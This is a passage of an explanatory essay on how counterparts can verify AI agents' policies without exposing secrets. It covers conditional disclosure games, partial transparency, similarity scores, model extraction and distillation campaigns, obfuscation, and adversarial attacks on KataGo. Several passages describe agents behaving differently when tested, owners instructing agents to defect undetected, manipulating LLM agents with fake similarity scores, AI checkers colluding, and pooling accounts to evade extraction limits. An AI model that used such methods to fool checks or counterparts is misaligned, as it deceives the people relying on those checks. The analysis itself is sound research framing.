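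Silence is also harder to interpret when the other side may have a good reason for it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, mention costly disclosure and uncertainty about whether a player can prove anything. This uncertainty matters particularly for software agents, since a buyer can hardly fault a seller for having a neural network that comes with no proofs. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) adds that a firm may stay silent because it doesn't know which facts its investors would welcome. People also don't always draw the conclusion the theory predicts. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, report that participants in earlier experiments often withheld bad news, and that recipients remained too optimistic about what they hadn't seen.

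### Disclosing only to a committed counterpart

The high-cost seller would prove its cost if it could be sure of getting something in return. Suppose the buyer submits a program that pays 90 to a seller that proves a cost of 80 and offers 20 to any other seller. The high-cost seller submits a program that discloses its cost only if the buyer's program contains this commitment. Every sale then goes through. The high-cost seller makes 10. The buyer makes 80 when the seller is low-cost and 10 when it is high-cost, for an average of 45 instead of 40. The low-cost seller still sells at 20 and makes nothing.

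DiGiovanni and Clifton, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, turned this idea into a general theory. Each player first learns its type, meaning everything it knows privately. All players then simultaneously submit commitment devices. Each device determines, based on the other players' devices, which players will see its owner's type and which action to take. A device can withhold its owner's type but can't show a false one.

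The devices carry out a plan that gives every player an action for each combination of types. If all the players submit the agreed devices, the devices disclose the players' types to one another and follow the plan. If one player submits something else, the other devices share their players' types among themselves, withhold them from that player and punish it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem, which is game theorists' name for a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can occur in equilibrium. In their games, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that meet two conditions:

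- The payoffs are feasible, meaning that some plan produces them. The plan may use a random signal that all players can see.
- The payoffs are interim individually rational. Each player, knowing its own type but not the others', expects at least as much as it could get if all the others punished it as hard as they could.

The second condition explains why disclosure has to be conditional. A player that knew the others' types might be able to avoid the punishment, so the devices must hide those types from a deviator. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that, for this reason, an earlier proposal in which devices disclosed their types to everyone supports fewer outcomes.

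The machine sale meets both conditions. Either side can hold the other to 0 by refusing to trade, and nobody gets less than 0 under the plan. But the plan is not incentive compatible, meaning that someone could gain by lying. A low-cost seller that pretended to have a high cost would sell at 90 and make 70. In an earlier theorem by Françoise Forges (2013), players cannot prove their types, so equilibrium payoffs must also be incentive compatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop that requirement because a low-cost seller cannot prove that its cost is high. Dropping it matters because in some bargaining problems no efficient outcome is incentive compatible.

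The buyer's gain can come at the seller's expense. If the buyer believes there is an 80% chance that the seller's cost is 80, it offers 80 without any proof. Every sale already goes through, and a low-cost seller makes 60. The conditional program would add no sales, but it would raise the buyer's average gain from 20 to 24. The high-cost seller would gain 10, and the low-cost seller would lose all of its 60.

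### Programs that disclose on conditions

The devices in the proof recognize only one exact set of partners, so they are as brittle as Tennenholtz's comparison of source code. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also designed a program that responds to how other programs behave. It builds on Oesterheld's program, which cooperates unconditionally with a small probability e and otherwise copies its simulated opponent. In the new program, cooperating means disclosing one's type and following the plan. The program simulates its counterpart and cooperates if the counterpart would do both. Otherwise it usually punishes.

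Private information makes it harder to end the chain of simulations. Some program has to cooperate without simulating further, but the buyer's program can't pay the right price without the seller's cost. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with a second random signal, which makes copies of the program cooperate without further simulation at the same depth in the chain. Each then has the other's private information when it has to act. The signal doesn't reveal the depth, so a program can't use it to distinguish a simulation from the real interaction.

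Because the program sometimes cooperates outright, a counterpart can exploit it slightly. By submitting a different program, a player gains at most

u[1/(1 − e)² − 1],

where u is the largest payoff that anyone could get. If u is 80 in the machine sale, the limit is 8.6 at e = 0.05 and 1.6 at e = 0.01. The high-cost seller makes only 10 from the deal, so 8.6 is a lot to risk.

A smaller e makes the program much slower. The chain is sure to end only when two draws in a row fall below e, which takes roughly 400 levels of simulation on average at e = 0.05 and 10,000 at e = 0.01. Oesterheld's program takes 19 at e = 0.05. The number of simulations also grows exponentially with depth, unless the software can store and reuse results. The construction shows that such programs can exist, but two firms could hardly run it as written.

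### What conditional disclosure requires

The seller must be able to prove its cost. Invoices may establish a cost of 80, but a minimum price in the agent's instructions does not, because the seller writes those instructions. A seller with a cost of 20 could tell its agent to refuse anything below 80 and then show the policy to the buyer. The buyer would learn how the agent will act but nothing about the cost. If the seller can't change the policy afterwards, the buyer has to pay 80 or go without the machine. Simulating a policy can therefore reveal facts about the policy itself, such as the agent's threshold for giving in to threats, but not what a deal is worth to the agent's owner.

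Disclosure may also expose more than the relevant fact. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), a longer version of the same work, analyzes two countries on the verge of war over a territory. The first offers a split, and if the second rejects it, they fight. For illustration, suppose the territory is worth 1 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The second country wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. The first country thinks a weak army is more likely and offers 0.2, the least a weak country would accept. A strong country expects 0.6 from fighting, so it rejects the offer and they go to war.

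The strong country could let inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point in its defenses. The first country would then offer 0.6, which is no better for the strong country than war, and would also attack the weak point. With a conditional device, the strong country admits the inspectors only if the first country commits to offering 0.7 and leaving the weak point alone. The first country keeps 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 it expects from war.

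DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that the strong country would prove its strength unconditionally if it could do so without exposing the weak point. In their model, however, it would gain nothing from this, because the offer of 0.6 only matches what it expects from fighting. They expect AI agents to face the same problem as the country with the weak point, because an agent whose neural network lacks cleanly separated parts may be unable to show one fact about itself without exposing others.

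The promise not to attack works because the attack is one of the actions the device controls. A buyer's program can commit to paying 90, but it doesn't control how the buyer uses the seller's cost figures next year.

The seller also has to see the buyer's program, or it can't know that the program will pay 90. But a program that will pay 90 shows that the machine is worth at least 90 to the buyer. In the theory this doesn't hurt the buyer, because the players submit their programs at the same time. If a low-cost seller saw the buyer's program before choosing its own, it could hold out for much more than 20. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that a counterpart may be able to read private information from shared code without disclosing any of its own. They suggest keeping the strategy code separate from the private facts, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box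 that deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on something it shouldn't.

Finally, the two programs have to be compatible. Any price from 80 to 100 would let the high-cost seller trade, and the folk theorem doesn't determine which one the programs will use. If the seller's program discloses only to a buyer that pays 95 and the buyer's program pays at most 85, the seller discloses nothing and the sale fails, just as it did when the cost was secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton also doubt that agents trained by different developers would understand each other's commitments unless the developers had coordinated in advance.

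## How much a counterpart must learn before cooperation holds

The coffee supplier only wants to know whether the retailer's agent takes the discount and then cancels, and most of the agent's policy has nothing to do with that. This casts doubt on the second premise in the argument for keeping a policy closed, that a counterpart can't check an agent without having its policy. To find out how much a counterpart needs, game theorists study partial transparency, in which each program gets only limited information about the other.

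Earlier work called this translucency and found that it allows cooperation in more cases. However, Critch and colleagues point out that those results assume the players know that the others are rational, which may be unrealistic for today's software and institutions. Duclaux and colleagues instead specify exactly what a program does with incomplete information.

### Acting on a belief about the other program

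In this model, each owner submits a program from the same finite list, which both know. Each submitted program receives a belief about its counterpart, which assigns a probability to every program on the list, but it can't read the counterpart's code. Under full transparency, the belief assigns 100% to the program the other owner submitted. Under no transparency, the belief is the same whatever the other owner submits.

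The program then needs a rule for acting on this belief. DupocBot, for example, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. The new version of DupocBot runs this check on every program on the list and adds up the probabilities of those that pass. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution.

Suppose a delivery firm's agent of this kind assigns a 50% chance to facing a copy of itself, 25% to facing a program that always cooperates, and 25% to facing one that always defects. The copy and the unconditional cooperator pass the check, and their probabilities total 75%. The agent cooperates if its caution is 0.7 and defects if its caution is 0.8.

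Unlike the original DupocBot, this version is exploitable. The agent with a caution of 0.7 cooperates even if it actually faces the program that always defects.

### Changes that the counterpart can't see

An owner has undetectable deviations if it can always change what its program does without changing what the counterpart observes. More exactly, for any program the owner might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action, the owner must be able to substitute a program that takes that action on receiving that belief and gives the counterpart the same belief as the original did.

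Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both owners have undetectable deviations, partial transparency achieves nothing. The possible outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game, at least when owners pick one program each and don't randomize among several. For the delivery firms, the proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that two programs are in equilibrium and both firms help each other.
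2. The first firm could swap its program for one that looks the same to the second firm but defects.
3. The second firm's program acts only on its belief. The belief hasn't changed, so the program still helps.
4. The first firm now saves 3 hours instead of 2. It had a reason to switch, so the two programs were not in equilibrium after all.

The same reasoning rules out every outcome in which either firm would gain by changing only its own action. The equilibria of the original game remain possible, because the owners can submit programs that ignore their beliefs and play the equilibrium actions. The delivery firms therefore return to mutual defection.

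The proof considers each owner separately, so it also shows which owners have to reveal something. If either delivery firm can deviate undetected, it will defect, and the other then has no reason to help. But when Alice hires an honest assistant from Bobble, she would gain nothing by changing her own action, so her policy can stay secret. Only Bobble, which is tempted to cheat, has to show that it won't.

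Bobble doesn't have to reveal the agent's whole policy, either. A counterpart only needs to observe something that would change if the agent stopped cooperating. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the economist Bengt Holmström's 1979 result that an extra signal can improve an employment contract only if it reveals something about the employee's actions that the outcome doesn't.

The coffee supplier needs a signal that would change if the retailer's agent started cancelling discounted orders. If the retailer sent all of its code except the part that handles cancellations, the supplier would be no better able to trust the agent. Answers to test questions are also not enough if the agent can recognize a test and behave differently outside it.

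Handing over a complete neural network may not help much more. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that the weights are millions of numbers with no readable structure, and that different weights can produce the same behavior. Feeding one network's weights into another would also take too much computing power. Lin and colleagues instead had language models write policies as readable code and revise them in response to each other's code. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a task where agents gather food on a grid. But it makes the policy easier to understand by exposing all of it, which an owner with secrets wants to avoid.

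### How much information eight simple programs need

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how cooperation changes as programs learn more about each other, using the delivery firms' payoffs and eight programs. One always cooperates and one always defects. Four simulate how the opponent treats certain other programs and respond to that. The last two are DupocBot and its mirror image, which cooperates by default.

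The beliefs came from two kinds of signal, both of which put the most probability on the programs that most resemble the one actually submitted. The behavioral signal compares two programs by counting how many of the eight possible opponents they treat differently. The syntactic signal counts the edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

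For each signal, the researchers raised transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and looked for equilibria in which both sides always cooperate. The table shows the lowest transparency at which they found one.

| Caution | Behavioral signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

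Full cooperation becomes possible abruptly as transparency rises. With the behavioral signal and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation is also possible at 0.48. At a caution of 1, programs cooperate only if they are certain, so even a transparency of 0.99 isn't enough.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level, so the researchers also simulated populations in which higher-scoring programs become more common. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs. At or above the threshold, every population ended in full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling and cooperated about 20% of the time.

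The transparency scale measures information about which program the opponent is. If all eight programs are equally likely, identifying the opponent takes three bits, since three yes-or-no questions are enough. Transparency is the average share of those three bits provided by a program drawn at random from the belief about the opponent. A signal that revealed only which half of the list the opponent came from would provide one bit, for a transparency of 1/3. A transparency of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits.

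Even at a transparency of 0.07, a counterpart that knew how the beliefs were made could identify an owner's program exactly. The programs receive the whole belief rather than one random pick from it, and in these experiments each of the eight programs produces a different belief at any transparency above 0. Securing cooperation at 0.07 therefore doesn't mean that the owner has kept 93% of its policy secret. The thresholds show only how strong the evidence has to be before these particular programs respond to it.

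This also explains why cooperation can fail even when every deviation is detectable. At a transparency of 0.01, swapping one program for another changes the counterpart's belief slightly, but not enough to move the total across the caution threshold, so the swap goes unpunished.

The numbers in the table don't apply to large AI models. The experiment assumes that the opponent is one of eight known programs, each equally likely, but nobody could list all the policies a large model might follow under its owner's instructions. A single added instruction could also make a model betray one partner without changing the rest of its behavior. The behavioral measure gives every opponent equal weight, so by that measure the model would look almost identical to an honest one.

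Even for the eight programs, the clean thresholds depend on an open question in logic. In two of the pairings, DupocBot's choice depends on whether a short enough proof exists that a search for another proof fails. The table assumes that none exists. If one does, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in separate ranges at low transparency. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains before the theory applies to language models, and they suggest that tools for studying a network's internal workings could help.

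In one paper, cooperation always means collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other, so keeping the agents' policies secret from one another can protect third parties.

### Cooperating on the strength of one number

Agents can also cooperate if each sees only a single number that measures how different their policies are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this for a Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs can be the same as the delivery firms', apart from an extra hour for each side in every outcome.

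Suppose each firm gives its agent a threshold. Each agent sees the difference between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, with a separate error for each agent. An agent cooperates if this number is no higher than its own threshold, and otherwise defects.

If the firms choose thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4, the difference is 1/4. The first agent helps if its error is at most 1/4, which happens 25% of the time. The second helps if its error is at most 1/2, which happens 50% of the time. Being helped saves a firm 3 hours and helping takes it 1 hour, so the first firm expects to save 3 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 hours and the second 3 × 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25 hours.

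The first firm does better here because it helps less, which seems to give both firms a reason to lower their thresholds. But if both choose 1, neither has a reason to change. The difference is then 0, both agents always help, and each firm saves 2 hours. If one firm lowers its threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most 1/2, both agents see numbers that are higher by x. The other agent now helps with probability 1 − x. The firm's own agent sees higher numbers and also has a lower threshold, so it helps with probability 1 − 2x. The firm expects to save

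3(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 2 − x hours.

So the firm loses x. Lowering the threshold by more than 1/2 makes the firm worse off, because its own agent has already stopped helping and the other agent helps less and less. Raising the threshold above 1 also makes the other agent less cooperative, and it saves the firm nothing.

This works only if help saves the other firm at least twice the time it takes to give. If a delivery saved the other firm just 1.5 hours, the same calculation would give 0.5 + 0.5x, and each firm would gain by lowering its threshold. The firms also have to settle on the same threshold. Always defecting is an equilibrium, and so is any shared threshold above 0 and up to 1, but at 0.5 the agents help only half the time and each firm saves only 1 hour.

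In this example, the size of the errors doesn't matter as long as there is a limit to it. If the errors were ten times as large, the firms could choose thresholds ten times as high and get the same result. Without a limit, the agents couldn't always cooperate.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that an even simpler signal, with only two values, can support every outcome that full access to source code can. The signal is 0 if both owners have submitted the agreed policies and 1 otherwise. The policies carry out the agreement when they see 0 and punish when they see 1. In theory, then, one bit can replace the whole policy, and premise 2 is false. But it is hard to produce a bit that the counterpart can trust.

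Similarity also has an advantage over reading code, because two programs that read each other's code can settle on an unequal bargain. With a sensible measure of similarity, the best equilibrium in a game like the delivery firms' gives both sides the same payoff. A sensible measure, for example, never rates another policy as more similar to a given policy than an exact copy. The proof covers symmetric games, in which both players face the same choices and payoffs. It doesn't cover the retailer and the supplier, who play different roles, and it's not obvious what would make a buying policy similar to a selling policy.

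### Whether agents learn to cooperate this way

Two agents that learn by trial and error may never find a cooperative equilibrium. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues tested this with neural networks in a harder version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating and defecting are complicated functions that a network has to learn. Each side gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The networks took turns improving their play against each other, and each received a noisy measure of how much their outputs differed.

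In 26 runs without preparation, the networks generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. A network gains from being similar to its opponent only if the opponent already rewards similarity. Until then, defecting is the best reply, so neither network starts cooperating.

The researchers then added a preparation stage, in which each network learned to do well against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. With this stage, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff rose to about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the preparation but cooperated less once they trained against each other. Because each network prepared separately, two firms could do the same without showing each other anything, though both would have to choose to do it.

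### Who could compute the number

The paper suggests that a mediator could tell the agents how different their policies are, or that the agents might observe that their policies come from the same code base. In the experiments, this difference is the average distance between the two networks' outputs on a sample of inputs. A mediator could therefore compute it by running both policies and comparing their outputs, without reading the code or weights of either. The sampled inputs include hypothetical values of the difference, so the comparison covers how each policy would treat more and less similar opponents.

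The owners would still have to let the mediator run their policies, trust it to report the result honestly, and trust each other not to tamper with that result. Suppose both delivery firms have agreed on a threshold of 1, but one can sometimes make the other's agent see a difference of zero. The cheating firm lowers its own threshold to 1/2, so its agent never helps. If the tampering works with probability m, the other agent helps with probability (1 + m)/2 and the cheating firm expects to save 1.5(1 + m) hours. When m is greater than 1/3, that is more than the 2 hours it would save by cooperating honestly.

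A shared code base is easier to verify, since two firms might know that they rent the same language model. But each firm adds its own instructions, and one could instruct its agent to defect. The other firm could not detect this deviation, because the code base would stay the same.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, computed similarity scores for language models without using their code or weights. They gave five models the same 150 questions from each of four public tests, covering moral choices, personality, expert knowledge and decision theory. In one version, the score was usually the share of questions on which two models gave the same answer. In another, each model judged its similarity to another model from the other's answers, explanations or both. Answers to public test questions like these would reveal little about a retailer's pricing rules.

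The researchers had first told nine models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, that they would play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent with a given similarity score. Six always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in 7 of 10 trials, and never at higher scores.

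With computed similarity scores based on agreement about moral choices or personality, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gains from cooperation. Agreement on the expert-knowledge questions was so low that the models almost always defected. When the models judged their similarity themselves, they achieved between 40% and 80% of the possible gains. They often considered themselves far more alike than their answers to the expert questions showed.

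The Gemini and Claude models cooperated even when the researchers told them that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. The DeepSeek and Gemma models mostly recognized such scores as meaningless, but sometimes cooperated anyway when the score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use made-up scores to manipulate agents.

Many of the models cooperate when the score is high, reasoning that a similar agent will probably make the same choice. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since defecting doesn't cause the other agent to defect. The owners in the earlier theory can avoid this dispute, because submitting a less cooperative policy changes the number the other agent sees. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, the models get the score before they choose, and defecting doesn't lower it.

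An owner could exploit this by letting its agent answer the test questions normally and then instructing it to defect in the actual deal. The score would stay high, and a counterpart that relied on it would cooperate and lose. To catch this, a mediator would have to test the agent under its owner's final instructions, on the kind of decision the deal depends on.

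## Copies that can be run but not read

A counterpart could check an agent by running its policy without reading it, as the mediator does when it compares two agents by their answers. If this kept the coffee retailer's secrets safe, it would refute premise 3, that whoever has the policy learns its secrets. Whether the secrets stay safe depends on where the policy runs and how much its answers reveal.

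### Where the policy runs

The retailer can keep the agent on its own server and let the supplier send it offers over the internet. The supplier never gets the code or the weights, and the retailer can log the offers, limit them or stop answering. But the supplier can't tell whether the agent on the server is the one that will later buy the coffee.

Alternatively, the retailer can give the supplier a copy to run on its own machine. This also protects the supplier, whose test offers might otherwise reveal a planned price increase. But the retailer can no longer count or limit the supplier's questions, and it is hard to stop the supplier from reading the copy. Compiling a program turns its source code into machine instructions, which are tedious to read but not secret, and a network's weights remain ordinary lists of numbers. Encrypting the copy doesn't prevent this either, because an ordinary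 processor can only execute decrypted instructions. The key therefore has to be somewhere on the supplier's machine, where the supplier can look for it. Homomorphic encryption lets the copy run without being decrypted, but it is slow.

### What obfuscation can hide

Cryptographers have looked for a way to rewrite any program so that it still works but its text is useless to a reader. The strongest version of this goal, virtual black-box obfuscation, requires that the rewritten program reveal nothing that someone couldn't work out by submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method can do this for every program.

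Their proof constructs a program that betrays its secrets to anyone who has a copy, however scrambled. Roughly, suppose an agent contains a random password and a random reply, both far too long to guess, and follows two rules:

- If someone enters the password, the agent gives the reply.
- If someone submits a program, the agent runs that program on the password. If the program gives the correct reply, the agent prints its owner's secrets.

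A supplier that can only send questions to a server will never guess the password or write a program that replies to it correctly. But a supplier with an obfuscated copy can submit the copy to itself. Because obfuscation doesn't change what a program does, the submitted copy replies correctly to the password, and the supplier learns the secrets.

This agent runs another program and reacts to the result, which is exactly what Oesterheld's program does with its counterpart. So the theorem can't be dismissed as irrelevant to program games, even though nobody would write this agent on purpose. The theorem doesn't rule out hiding some policies, and cryptographers can obfuscate some simple programs, such as one that checks a password.

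Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same length give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell which one an obfuscated version came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this under well-studied cryptographic assumptions.

Suppose the retailer's program calculates a price limit of $9.50 per kilo from the profit margin on its coffee. Another program could contain just the number 9.50 and some padding to make it equally long. Since the obfuscated versions are indistinguishable and the second program doesn't contain the margin, the obfuscated version of the first can't reveal it. But the limit of $9.50 isn't protected, because both programs accept an offer of $9.50 and refuse one of $9.51.

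The known constructions are far too slow for a large neural network. Even with a perfect one, the supplier could question the copy as often as it liked, and a few questions would be enough to find a price limit.

### Ten answers for a price limit

Suppose the supplier knows only that the limit is between $5.00 and $15.23 per kilo, which leaves 1,024 possible values in whole cents. It asks whether the agent would pay $10.12. Either answer cuts the possible values to 512. The next question leaves 256, and after ten questions only one value remains. If the range were a thousand times as wide, the supplier would need only ten more questions.

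The supplier may not need the exact figure. Three answers already narrow the range from more than $10 to $1.28.

Limiting each supplier to three questions doesn't help much if suppliers share their answers, because four of them together have twelve, which is more than enough. The retailer can make pooling less effective by collecting all the questions before it answers any, so that no supplier can adapt its question to an earlier answer. Ten questions chosen in advance divide the range into only 11 parts, with about 93 possible values in each.

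### Millions of answers for a model

Code and weights are much larger secrets than a price limit, but a competitor doesn't need to recover them exactly. It can train its own model on the agent's answers until the two behave alike. This technique is called distillation, and AI companies also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) uses "extraction" both for copying a competitor's model this way and for recovering a model's training data or prompts.

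Extraction is about as old as selling access to models online. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces it to a 2016 paper by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who made faithful copies of decision trees and other simple models with a moderate number of queries. By 2024, researchers had recovered part of the weights of commercial language models. *Let Them Steal* (2026) notes a 2022 experiment in which a copy outperformed the original on some benchmarks.

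AI companies now report extraction on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September with larger numbers:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
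|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad), and listed GPT, Gemini and Grok models among the targets as well as Claude. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI had also complained to US lawmakers about DeepSeek in February, and that the American developers face accusations of training on other people's data without permission.

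The figures in the table come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. The figures count exchanges and don't measure how much a competitor copied. Zhipu, for example, used many of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains from the earlier campaigns "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not say precisely how large the gains were.

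The reports are more useful as evidence that competitors can pool data from many accounts. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group, and some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. SenseTime, another Chinese company, used transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. A limit on each account therefore doesn't cap what a determined competitor can collect.

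A supplier that wants to check whether an agent keeps its word might ask a few hundred questions. Even Xiaomi's campaign, the smallest in the table, was more than a thousand times that size, so the supplier is unlikely to end up with a copy of a leading model. The retailer's agent could be easier to copy, because a competitor that starts from the same free model only has to learn what the retailer's training changed.

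### What limits, rounding and noise do to the check

Limiting the number of questions also makes the check less reliable. Suppose the agent cancels in 1% of the situations that come up in the coffee trade, and the supplier tests it on situations drawn at random. The supplier needs 299 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one cancellation. With ten tests, it has the same chance only if the agent cancels at least 26% of the time. Ten answers, which would reveal the price limit exactly, are therefore far too few to show whether the agent keeps its word.

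The retailer does better to restrict what the answers contain, and could tell the supplier only whether the agent canceled in each test. An agent that never cancels gives the same answer 299 times, so the supplier learns that it passed and nothing about its prices. If the agent cancels when a rival's price is low enough, the answers can reveal how low, but such an agent has failed the check anyway.

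The retailer could also report a single result for the whole batch, which reveals no more than one yes-or-no answer. But a supplier that can submit batches one after another needs only ten to find a threshold with 1,024 possible values. And a supplier that learns only that there was a cancellation somewhere in the batch can't tell whether the agent broke its promise or rejected moldy coffee.

If the supplier has to see prices, the retailer can round them. With bands of 32 cents, five answers identify the band, and further questions reveal nothing more. But the supplier then can't check any promise about prices more precisely than 32 cents.

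Adding noise helps hide the price limit but can ruin the check. Suppose the agent gives the wrong answer at random a quarter of the time. Each answer then carries about 0.19 bits of information instead of 1, so finding the price limit takes about 53 answers instead of ten. But an agent that never cancels now appears to cancel in 25% of the tests, and one that cancels in 1% of situations appears to do so in 25.5%. To tell them apart with a 5% chance of error either way, the supplier needs roughly 80,000 tests, more than 250 times as many as without noise. If the retailer uses noise at all, it should add it to answers about prices and leave answers about cancellations exact.

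The American agencies recommend that AI companies subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers, but an honest counterpart can look a lot like a copier. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that the individual queries in an extraction attack look plausible and that suspicion builds only over many of them. A supplier that submits 299 similar offers in an afternoon could well trigger an alarm. If the server then alters its answers, the supplier is testing a policy that differs from the one it will deal with. The two firms would have to agree on the tests beforehand so the retailer can exempt them.

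### Practicing against a policy

A counterpart can also practice against a policy. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, which computers have played better than any human for about a decade. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacking program had run-only access, meaning it could submit any board position to KataGo's network and see how the network responded, but had no access to the weights.

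The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. It won without playing Go well, by luring KataGo into letting it surround and capture a ring-shaped group of stones, a danger that amateurs easily learn to see. Human experts could use the same trick to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

An owner that knows about such a weakness might hope to train it away. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses, and each of them failed against newly trained attackers:

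- KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to the program's training. The improved KataGo never lost to the original attacker. After the researchers retrained the attacker, using 8% as much computing power as the defense had taken, it won 92% of the time.
- The researchers trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of its games.
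- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, an architecture from image recognition. The ring attack worked on that too.

The training did make KataGo harder to beat. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that the attacker with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games when the defender searched eight times as much before each move. But a different attacker still won 42% of games against the same defender at a far higher level of search.

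*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the older type of network with a transformer and cut the success rate of a known ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. This is an improvement, but KataGo's developer had previously cut a known attack's success rate to 0%, and a retrained version of the attack still succeeded. KataGo released its first official transformer models in July 2026 and describes them as stronger than all its earlier models. The 2024 results give little reason to expect the new architecture alone to remove the weakness.

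Go is a zero-sum game, so KataGo's owner had nothing to gain from letting an opponent practice against it. The retailer does have something to gain, because the supplier's test may win the retailer a 10% discount. The retailer can also make practice difficult by keeping the agent on its own server. One of the attackers on KataGo needed the equivalent of 500 days of computing on one graphics processor before it won 60% of its games against a defender with a modest amount of search. The supplier could practice that much with a copy on its own machine, but not with a few hundred questions.

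Secrecy doesn't fully protect the retailer either. Wang and colleagues' attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that it hadn't been trained against. A supplier that guesses which free model the retailer started from could practice on that model and then try its most successful tactics on the retailer's agent.

### Testing against a hidden model of the power grid

Engineers already use run-only access in Australia's electricity industry. A company that wants to connect a solar farm to the grid needs to know how its equipment will behave alongside everyone else's, for example after a fault on a power line. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) has a detailed model of the grid in four states that could simulate this. But AEMO's *Connections Simulation Tool FAQs* explains that AEMO doesn't share the model because it contains confidential information.

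Since November 2022, developers, equipment manufacturers and consultants have been able to test plants against AEMO's model of the grid without seeing all of it. They upload a model of their own plant to AEMO's *Connections Simulation Tool* and run the studies there.

AEMO combines this technical barrier with contracts and limits on use. Users sign an access agreement, then apply for each case and pay a fee to have it set up. They go through the same process to test other disturbances. The tool's computers are not connected to AEMO's internal systems, according to *March 2023 Webinar QA* (2023) from ESIG, an association of grid engineers. These limits help because a developer might learn something about a neighboring plant from how the simulated grid responds near it, much as the supplier learns the price limit from the agent's replies.

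AEMO (2023) reported that 14 organizations had signed up for the tool after about a year, but only two were actively using it. Those two were able to assess their plants in a model of the whole market without buying their own simulation systems. Britain's National Energy System Operator is developing a similar tool and expects it to speed up new connections because users would no longer need extensive confidentiality agreements.

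AEMO can offer this service because it already has the confidential models. Under its *Modelling requirements*, applicants submit some of their source code to AEMO alone. AEMO acts as a neutral examiner that every company has to trust, and two firms in the coffee trade may not have such an examiner.

AEMO also has a reason to keep the simulation accurate, because it has to run the real grid once the new plant is connected, whereas a retailer that runs its own test server has a reason to make its agent look more reliable than it is.

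## Zero-knowledge proofs about a hidden policy

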